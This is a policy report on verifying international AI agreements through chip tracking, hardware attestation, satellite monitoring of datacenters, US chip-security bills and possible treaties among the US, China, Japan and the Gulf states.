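Several proposals would have the hardware itself provide evidence of the computations it runs, which engineers call attestation. Some recent chips have a protected area that can cryptographically sign a statement about the software they are running. In principle, a developer could use these statements to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Ansari reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's version did not yet work across many chips at once, although a large training run uses thousands.

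Another method, proof of training, would work more like an audit:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights and records which data it used in between.
2. The chips store a short digital fingerprint of each copy, which the developer cannot alter later.
3. Inspectors choose a few segments of the run and repeat the calculations on a cluster that both sides trust.
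4. If the results match the saved copies, the developer's account of those segments is probably true.

Repeating a few segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Inspectors can also use it to catch a developer who understates the size of a run. But existing versions are not provably secure, and someone would have to build the shared cluster and persuade each government that the other had not tampered with it. The audit also covers only the chips inspectors know about, so it depends on an accurate count of chips.

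### How ready the methods are

Ansari's taxonomy rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. "Currently deployable" means working systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the most relevant ratings.

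| Method | What it helps to establish | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are | Deployable for rough detection |
| Physical inspection | How many chips are at a site | Deployable |
| Operators' records | Who is using the chips | Deployable |
| Workload classification | Whether they are training a model | Deployable if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | How many chips exist and who has them | Near-term |
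| Location check in software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Meter on the chip | How many calculations it has done | Requires R&D |
| Attested workloads and proof of training | What the chips computed | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic approval by several governments | Whether a training run may start | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have disclosed. Still, the ratings suggest fairly clearly that a government can regulate companies on its own territory with the methods that are ready, whereas a treaty between rivals needs several that aren't. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough that new hardware could be imposed on the industry until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Meters on chips could be in wide use at about the same time if work began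 now.

Ansari makes the problem a little easier by distinguishing companies from states. Hardware that stops a company from cheating may not stop a state with its own laboratories. But even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, so the hardware only has to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later, like a seal on a nuclear store, not withstand every attack. A more serious danger is that someone compromises the design or the factory, because every chip would then have the same flaw.

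Better engineering will not remove the political objections. Records detailed enough to prove what a company computed may also expose its trade secrets or its customers' data. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible. A registry of everyone who owns advanced chips would be useful to an oppressive government, or to large AI companies that wanted to keep smaller rivals out. Importing countries object most to features that would let the United States switch off their chips. Checking how chips are used does not require that power, so governments would find it easier to agree on a chip that reports its location than on one that stops working in the wrong place.

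### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that combines some of these checks. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional way for datacenters to monitor the health of their chips. Customers install a program, now called Fleet Intelligence, on the machines that contain their GPUs. It reads power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change anything on the machine, and Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check this.

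The service also uses the delay between the chips and Nvidia's servers to estimate where the chips are. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, compares the estimate's accuracy to that of guessing a location from an internet address. That is accurate enough to suggest which country the chips are in, but the method is much weaker than a check designed to resist cheating.

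The software also runs an integrity check at least once a day, but only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The chip signs measurements of its own firmware and settings, and another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. The older Hopper generation is excluded, including the H200, which the US government has been willing to let Nvidia sell to China. The check shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not what model the chip is training.

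On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as OpenAI's Texas datacenter had a year ago. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. The requirement seems to leave out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, so a smuggler posing as one might never have to install the software.

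### The American chip-security bills

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

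Under the Act's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, that mechanism could be periodic audits at the customer's site instead of a timed message. Rehman objects that an operator who can predict an audit can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, but the quoted passage doesn't prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

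The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has since made the association's claim much harder to defend, at least for ordinary datacenters with honest operators.

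Nvidia also argued in October that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity. But confirmed cases are a poor measure of smuggling, because smugglers try to hide it. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the compute in chips smuggled through 2025 is about a tenth of ChinaTalk's figure for China's total compute.

As of December 5, 2026, the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They also agreed to attach the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A smaller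 bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* explains that it would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information produced. An employee who knows who the real customer is could tell BIS more than a location check could.

### Why China questioned Nvidia about the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' statements that the technology to locate and remotely disable Nvidia's chips was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had such a feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and in December it said they had no hardware tracking technology either.

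The security complaint also suited the Chinese government, which wanted to promote domestic chips and was urging companies to avoid the H20 that summer. But a country that runs hospitals or power grids on foreign chips has good reason to ask who else can control them, and US officials would ask the same about Huawei's chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by arguing that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose such a law next year. Operators of advanced chips would need licenses, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

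A chip that can sign its location could use much of the same secure hardware to check a license, so a promise about current features may not reassure Beijing about future ones. Nvidia's denial is still consistent with Fleet Intelligence, because the owner knowingly installs that software. But the distinction is harder to explain to a Chinese regulator now that Nvidia requires some foreign customers to use it.

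### Chinese chips

Inspectors could count Huawei's Ascend chips as easily as Nvidia's, and power monitoring works with any chip. But methods that depend on a chip's signature require trusting whoever vouches for the key. Nvidia puts secret keys into its GPUs at the factory and runs the service that checks them. For Ascend chips, Huawei or another Chinese company would presumably do both. American officials would have little reason to accept a Huawei signature as evidence that no illegal training run had happened, just as China doubts Nvidia's assurances about the H20.

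The authority to require such features is also divided between governments. Congress can make Nvidia add a location check to every chip it exports, but only the Chinese government can require this of Huawei. If the United States acts alone, its checks will cover Nvidia's chips, which China is trying to stop using, but not Huawei's.

One way around the problem is to use security designs that anyone can examine. Ansari describes a proposal for a small "guarantee processor", which would sit in a sealed case beside the AI chip, monitor what went in and out of the chip, and erase its own secrets if anyone opened the case. Its designers recommend publishing the blueprints so that American and Chinese engineers could both study them. The engineers would still need to check that the factories had followed the blueprints, probably by taking apart randomly chosen chips. Nobody has built a working version,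 and its designers expect that making it physically secure could take several years.

### When compute is a poor guide to danger

Even a perfect count of calculations would be useful only if it helped predict what a model can do, and training compute is becoming a weaker predictor. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training compute each year. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, or improve an existing model through fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

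Running models also matters more. A developer can let a model work longer on each question, generate many answers and choose the best, or give it tools and a memory. In his September paper on governing AI after training, Ansari suggests that with these methods, an ability that once took 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24. His figures are illustrative. At the working speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s, enough to exceed the American remote-access threshold, would need about 380 days to perform 10^25 operations but 38 days for 10^24. If Ansari is roughly right, clusters far too small to show up in satellite images could matter, and the low American threshold would be easier to justify.

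Training is also becoming easier to spread across many sites. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) using computers on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those are small models, and it is unclear whether developers using this method can keep up with the leading ones. But inspectors who look only for enormous buildings would miss a large training run that used many smaller ones.

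Despite these trends, compute remains a fair guide to how widely someone can use a model, because running it for millions of people, or running thousands of copies as agents, still takes many chips. Compute also helps regulators decide which developers to examine first. Most researchers Ansari reviews would keep training thresholds for that purpose and add tests of what the models can do.

Checking those tests across a border would be harder than counting chips. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models while they run, such as monitoring how customers use them, and found that companies already had the basic technology for 15. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. A foreign inspector would also need a way to confirm that the model a government submitted for testing was the one it used.

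## Which agreements could bridge the differences?

The most promising agreement is probably a modest one, in which the United States, China, Japan and the Gulf states tell one another about every AI cluster above about 100 megawatts. Governments could use their existing satellites to check much of what they were told, and nobody would have to give up any chips. An agreement that limited what developers build would need far more trust, or verification methods that aren't ready. Deals between the United States and its partners are easier to negotiate, but they leave out China.

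The table lists five possible agreements, starting with the least demanding, and what each party would gain and give up.

| Agreement | United States | China | Japan | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on whose law governs a datacenter | Gains certainty for its operators abroad; gives up some access to the data they hold | Gains protection for data abroad; gives up some power over its own cloud companies | Gains safe backups abroad; accepts foreign law in some datacenters at home | Gain customers; give up some authority over their own soil |
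| Mutual recognition of security and customer checks | Gains help with inspections; gives up the sole right to decide who passes | Takes no part; finds it harder to rent chips | Gains a say in the standards; must start inspecting datacenters | Gain a steadier chip supply; must open sites and records |
| Chips in return for safety duties | Gains influence over foreign safety rules; gives up some sales and must accept similar duties | Gains a route to better chips; must let outsiders check its developers | Gains influence as an equipment supplier; gives up its lightest rules | Keep their chips; give up voluntary-only rules on AI models |
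| Notification of very large clusters | Learns about Chinese clusters; discloses the most sites | Learns about American and Gulf clusters; gives up some secrecy | Learns things it could not find out alone; must make operators report | Gain a seat in the talks; give up some customer confidentiality |
| Treaty with limits and inspections | Gains assurance about China; gives up its lead | Stops the American lead from growing; must admit inspectors | Gains protection from other countries' models; gives up its plans for large ones | Gain the same protection; give up much of the business they are building |

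### Whose law governs a datacenter

A datacenter operator can face competing orders from the host state and its own home state because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, American and Chinese laws both make companies hand over data they hold abroad. Companies can choose by contract which law governs their private rights against each other, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, but a contract cannot bind a regulator.

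The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) makes the main proposal for settling such claims in advance, a framework governments can use to set up data embassies. The host and guest countries would agree on whose law applies, who may see the data, how to settle disputes and how the guest can move its work elsewhere. A joint commission could review audits regularly. The Forum also suggests time-limited guarantees that a host won't displace its guests when local demand surges, which would matter a lot while chips are scarce. The framework is a non-binding starting point for bilateral deals.

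Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes the idea as "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control", but a host that breaks its promise can still cut the power. Lawyers from Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, expect a datacenter treaty to aim for the highest practical level of immunity. That makes sense for a copy of Estonia's land register, but it creates a safety problem for a building with 50,000 AI chips. If local officials cannot enter, they cannot find out whether someone is training a dangerous model there. An agreement should therefore protect stored data but leave large training clusters open to inspection.

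The best precedents are the agreements that the United States makes under its CLOUD Act of 2018. These let police in one country request data from a company in the other without going through the other government. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. By October 2024 British authorities had made more than 20,000 requests to American companies, while American authorities had made 63 to British ones. The British agreement clearly works, but Britain uses it far more because the companies that hold the data are mostly American. The same would be true of datacenters, so Washington would have less reason than other governments to give up its claims.

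The analogy to CLOUD Act agreements fails in two ways. The agreements cover evidence of serious crimes, not who may order an operator to stop a training run, and American law reserves them for countries with strong protections for privacy and civil liberties, which would probably exclude China and the Gulf monarchies. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give foreign police or courts data stored in China without official approval. Rules on jurisdiction need no technical verification, but they require each government to trust the other's courts.

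### Mutual recognition of security and customer checks

An operator with datacenters in Japan and Abu Dhabi could soon face separate audits by Japanese, Emirati and American officials. Under mutual recognition, the three governments would agree on minimum standards and accept one another's inspections. If Japan's industry ministry had checked who owned a customer in Osaka, BIS would not ask an American chip seller to check again.

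*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) makes a similar proposal, to turn the American scheme for preapproved datacenters into "bilateral VEUs" (validated end users), with close allies helping to set and enforce the standards. An agreement between governments would set the limits, a common set of rules would cover inspections, and contracts between companies would apply the rules at each site. BIS has since abolished the scheme for datacenters, so the governments would have to create a replacement. The November rule also makes sellers responsible for what they know about a datacenter's customers, and it has no obvious way for a foreign government's certificate to satisfy that duty.

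Chavez had close allies in mind, and he thought countries with weaker institutions should face more American checks. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 is a useful starting point for the Gulf. Chavez reports that a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and that Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. But the companies have not published the text, and it seems to cover only the systems Microsoft operates. New Lines Institute (2026) proposes a tiered chip security framework for the UAE. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* recommends basic security conditions whenever a package gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of advanced compute.

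The Basel Accords show how common minimum rules can spread without a treaty. In 1988 banking supervisors from a small group of rich countries agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, partly because a bank that ignored it would have trouble doing business abroad. Nobody can force a member to comply, but the Basel Committee publishes reviews of its members' rules. In 2014 it rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant". The accords failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, in part because banks could meet the ratio while holding assets whose risk the formula greatly understated. A datacenter could similarly pass every item on a security checklist and still be easy for a foreign intelligence service to enter.

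When a bank collapses, its home country usually bears much of the cost, so the home supervisor has a strong reason to be strict. A datacenter inspector in Abu Dhabi may have less reason, since most of the harm may fall elsewhere if smugglers take chips or spies copy an American model there. Mutual recognition therefore needs surprise visits by the other governments as well as trust in the local inspector.

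The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, is a less encouraging precedent. Since 1996 its members have maintained common lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides whom to license. Members include the United States and Japan but not China, Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Changes need consensus, and Russia has been able to block them since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls outside the group on exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and exempted countries that adopted equivalent rules. This exemption, which includes Japan, is already a simple form of mutual recognition. An agreement on datacenters would have to go beyond Wassenaar's lists of goods and also cover who uses the goods after delivery.

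### Chips in return for safety duties

The United States currently grants access to chips mostly on the condition that they are kept away from China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would add safety as a condition. Only countries that accepted international safeguards for training advanced models and passed inspection could buy the best chips in large quantities. He wants to prevent "compute havens", places whose weak safety rules would attract developers as low taxes attract companies to tax havens.

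Only a few countries would have to enforce the agreement, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chip supply chain. Belfield would begin with a chip registry, then add audits and security features on the chips. At first, the registry would need reports from only six companies. Countries would begin to lose access to chips only in the last stage. He argues that they could not avoid this by stockpiling, because chips go out of date so quickly.

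The most detailed precedent is the "123 agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The United States can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have signed one, which requires them to accept international inspections and get American consent for certain uses of the material. The United States has about 25 such agreements, including with Japan, China and the UAE. In 2009 the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which experts call the "gold standard", and it has since opened four reactors. Saudi Arabia would not make the same promise, and its talks with the United States lasted years before the two governments announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating.

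This record suggests that a country will accept strict conditions if it badly wants the technology, but that its neighbor may hold out for better terms. The UAE anticipated this, and its agreement lets it ask to renegotiate if another Middle Eastern country gets a more favorable deal. The UAE would probably want the same protection in a chip agreement. Suspicion can also persist after conditions are agreed. The United States signed an agreement with China in 1985 but allowed no reactor exports under it until 1998, and in 2018 it tightened the rules because it feared military diversion. According to the National Academies, some experts want future agreements to rely more on access for inspectors.

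A reactor stays where the buyer built it for decades, while someone can copy an AI model out of a datacenter in hours. Cutting off chip supplies after a violation would slow the development of new models but would not recover one that had already been copied. But a country can buy a reactor from Russia, while nobody outside the American supply chain can yet sell large numbers of comparable chips. The United States therefore has more bargaining power over chips than over reactors, at least until China has enough chips to export.

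The largest obstacle is American law. BIS could probably write safety conditions into a license, but it has exempted the main Emirati buyers from needing one, and exports to Japan generally don't require one. Restoring a worldwide license requirement would revive the part of the Diffusion Rule that industry and foreign governments disliked most. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" breeds resentment, even if the country had little chance of leading in AI. The United States would also be asking Abu Dhabi to test models before release, though no federal law requires American companies to do so.

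Belfield expects Emirati and Saudi objections and admits that a chip agreement could further antagonize China. He replies that China would at least have a path to better chips if others could verify its assurances. War on the Rocks published a proposal for making such deals easier to enforce in the Gulf. It calls for "snapbacks" that would automatically reduce a customer's compute after a violation and restore it once auditors confirmed that the customer had fixed the problem. Outsiders can check that a developer ran the required tests, but the buyer also has to trust Washington not to use safety as an excuse to favor American companies.

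### A duty to notify at 100 megawatts

Under a notification agreement, each government would tell the others about its very large clusters but could build as many as it liked. The fullest published basis for such an agreement is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which covers notification as one part of a much larger system of checks. They note that a list of datacenters and owners is less useful to a rival than other declarations. Notification is therefore a good place to start.

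The United States briefly had a domestic version. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required owners to report clusters that had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, according to Ansari. About 50,000 H100s running at their peak 8-bit speed would reach that threshold.

A threshold of 100 megawatts is easier to observe from outside than a number of operations. At the roughly 2 kilowatts per GB200 chip that the figures of Phillips-Robins and colleagues imply for OpenAI's Texas datacenter, 100 megawatts would run about 50,000 chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* implies the same ratio for Nvidia's B200, with up to 2.5 million chips on a 5-gigawatt campus. The Carnegie Endowment counts each GB200 as about 2.5 H100s:

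50,000 × 2.5 = 125,000 H100-equivalents

125,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 5 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^19) = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

The second line uses the working speed assumed earlier for an H100. At that speed, a cluster at the threshold could reach California's training limit in just over three weeks, so governments would need to know about it before the owner switched it on. The notice could give the location, owner, operator, power capacity, and number and type of chips. The table applies this notification duty to clusters described earlier, assuming about 2 kilowatts for each GB200 or GB300.

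| Government | Would probably report | Would probably not report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI's Texas datacenter and many other large sites | Clusters just under the threshold |
| China | The 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou, if it uses more than 1 kilowatt per chip | Smaller sites linked by fast cables |
| Japan | The 400-megawatt Chiba datacenter, from 2028 | Noetra's 27,500 chips, unless they use more than 3.6 kilowatts each |
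| UAE | Stargate UAE, once it passes about 50,000 chips | The 35,000 chips first approved for G42, at about 70 megawatts |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's planned 500-megawatt campus, once enough of it is running | Humain's first 18,000 chips, at about 36 megawatts |

The United States would disclose far more sites than any other country. In April 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 23 large American AI datacenters, finished or under construction, and most were far above 100 megawatts. But much of that information is already public, so disclosure would be a smaller concession for Washington than it appears. China would disclose fewer sites but reveal more new information.

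Cheating at this scale would be risky. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find AI datacenters above about 10 megawatts, a tenth of the threshold, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In a test they cite, a computer program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. This is only one analysis, and it assumes nobody is trying to hide their datacenters. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot rule it out.

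Several gaps would remain even if everyone reported honestly:

- **Split clusters.** Two linked sites of 60 megawatts could do the work of one site of 120. The agreement could count linked datacenters together, as BIS does in its remote-access rule.
- **Third countries.** Malaysia would not be a party, so a Chinese company's cluster in Johor might go unreported. Governments could also report large clusters that their own companies rent abroad.
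- **Two governments, one building.** The UAE could report Stargate UAE as the host and the United States could report it as the home of OpenAI. It would be better for both to report, because a mismatch would be informative.
- **Use.** A notice would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.
- **Better chips.** Each new generation does more work per megawatt, so the threshold would have to fall over time. Huawei's chips generally need more electricity for the same work, which means China would have to report clusters with less computing power than American ones.
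- **Chips without a known owner.** Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Updating the threshold could be the hardest part politically. If every change needed consensus, China or the United States could block it, as Russia has blocked updates to much of Wassenaar's export control list. An automatic formula based on the efficiency of the latest chips would avoid a new negotiation each year.

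No known law in any of these countries forbids such notices, but their governments would need the power to demand the information. The United States lost its reporting requirement when Trump revoked Biden's order. Japan's AI law has no penalty for refusing an official request. China could collect much of the data through its national monitoring platform, although its secrecy laws might cover some sites. All the parties would probably want to exempt military datacenters, which would leave a serious gap because rivals fear those most.

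Notification needs some verification but little trust, and the governments could strengthen it later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, suggests informal checks at selected datacenters as a confidence-building measure outside any treaty. These could show that the most prominent developers were following agreed norms, but they could not provide any information about a secret facility.

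### A treaty with limits and inspections

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the strictest full treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The draft would:

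- ban training runs above 10^24 operations;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility;
- restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips until engineers developed hardware that could do more of the checking. Members could impose sanctions on countries that did not join and, as a last resort, disrupt dangerous projects.

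Other proposals set looser limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a training limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 operations, while Aguirre would set the limit at 10^27, as would Miotti and colleagues. The 100-megawatt cluster would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 in less than six hours, the 10^25 limit in a little over two days and the 10^27 limit in nearly eight months. The 10^24 limit is below the compute used to train some models already released by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows where the danger begins and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute.

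A low limit is safer if everyone obeys, but it is much harder to enforce. At the working speed used above, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days. They need only about one megawatt, and their building's cooling units would look like those of a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible as limits fall, because few companies make advanced chips and inspectors can shut down a site they know about. Finding hidden chips would fail first. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and whistleblowers.

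The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years, and most countries belong to it. It has monitored declared sites well but has been less effective at detecting secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large weapons program alongside the facilities it had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and built a bomb, and Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Inspections can warn other governments, but those governments still have to decide how to respond.

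Belfield, who proposes an agency for AI similar to the IAEA, answers the objection that software is intangible by noting that training needs enormous amounts of equipment and energy. That is true of the largest runs, but less so of a run at 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors can tell weapons-grade uranium from ordinary reactor fuel by measuring its enrichment, whereas the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work without any physical difference. The most awkward difference is that an AI treaty would have to inspect the United States and China most thoroughly of all, while the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that those two countries, as recognized nuclear weapon states, choose to open.

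Belfield doubts that China would join his proposed agency at first, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and American fear of espionage. An agency without China could still set useful standards for American allies, but it could not enforce a worldwide limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

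Present law would also need major changes. The US Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and Congress would probably have to pass a law admitting foreign inspectors to private datacenters, as it did for chemical plants in 1998. China would have to relax its secrecy rules. Japan and the Gulf states would need binding limits on training, which none of them has. Above all, the treaty would need strong verification, because it is meant for parties that do not trust each other.

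Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would delay useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some new opportunities for authoritarian control. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist, and they lay out stages that would build up to the full agreement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably think the drawbacks worth accepting, while someone who puts it far lower would not. That disagreement about risk is a bigger obstacle than the choice of limit, and better inspections alone won't resolve it.
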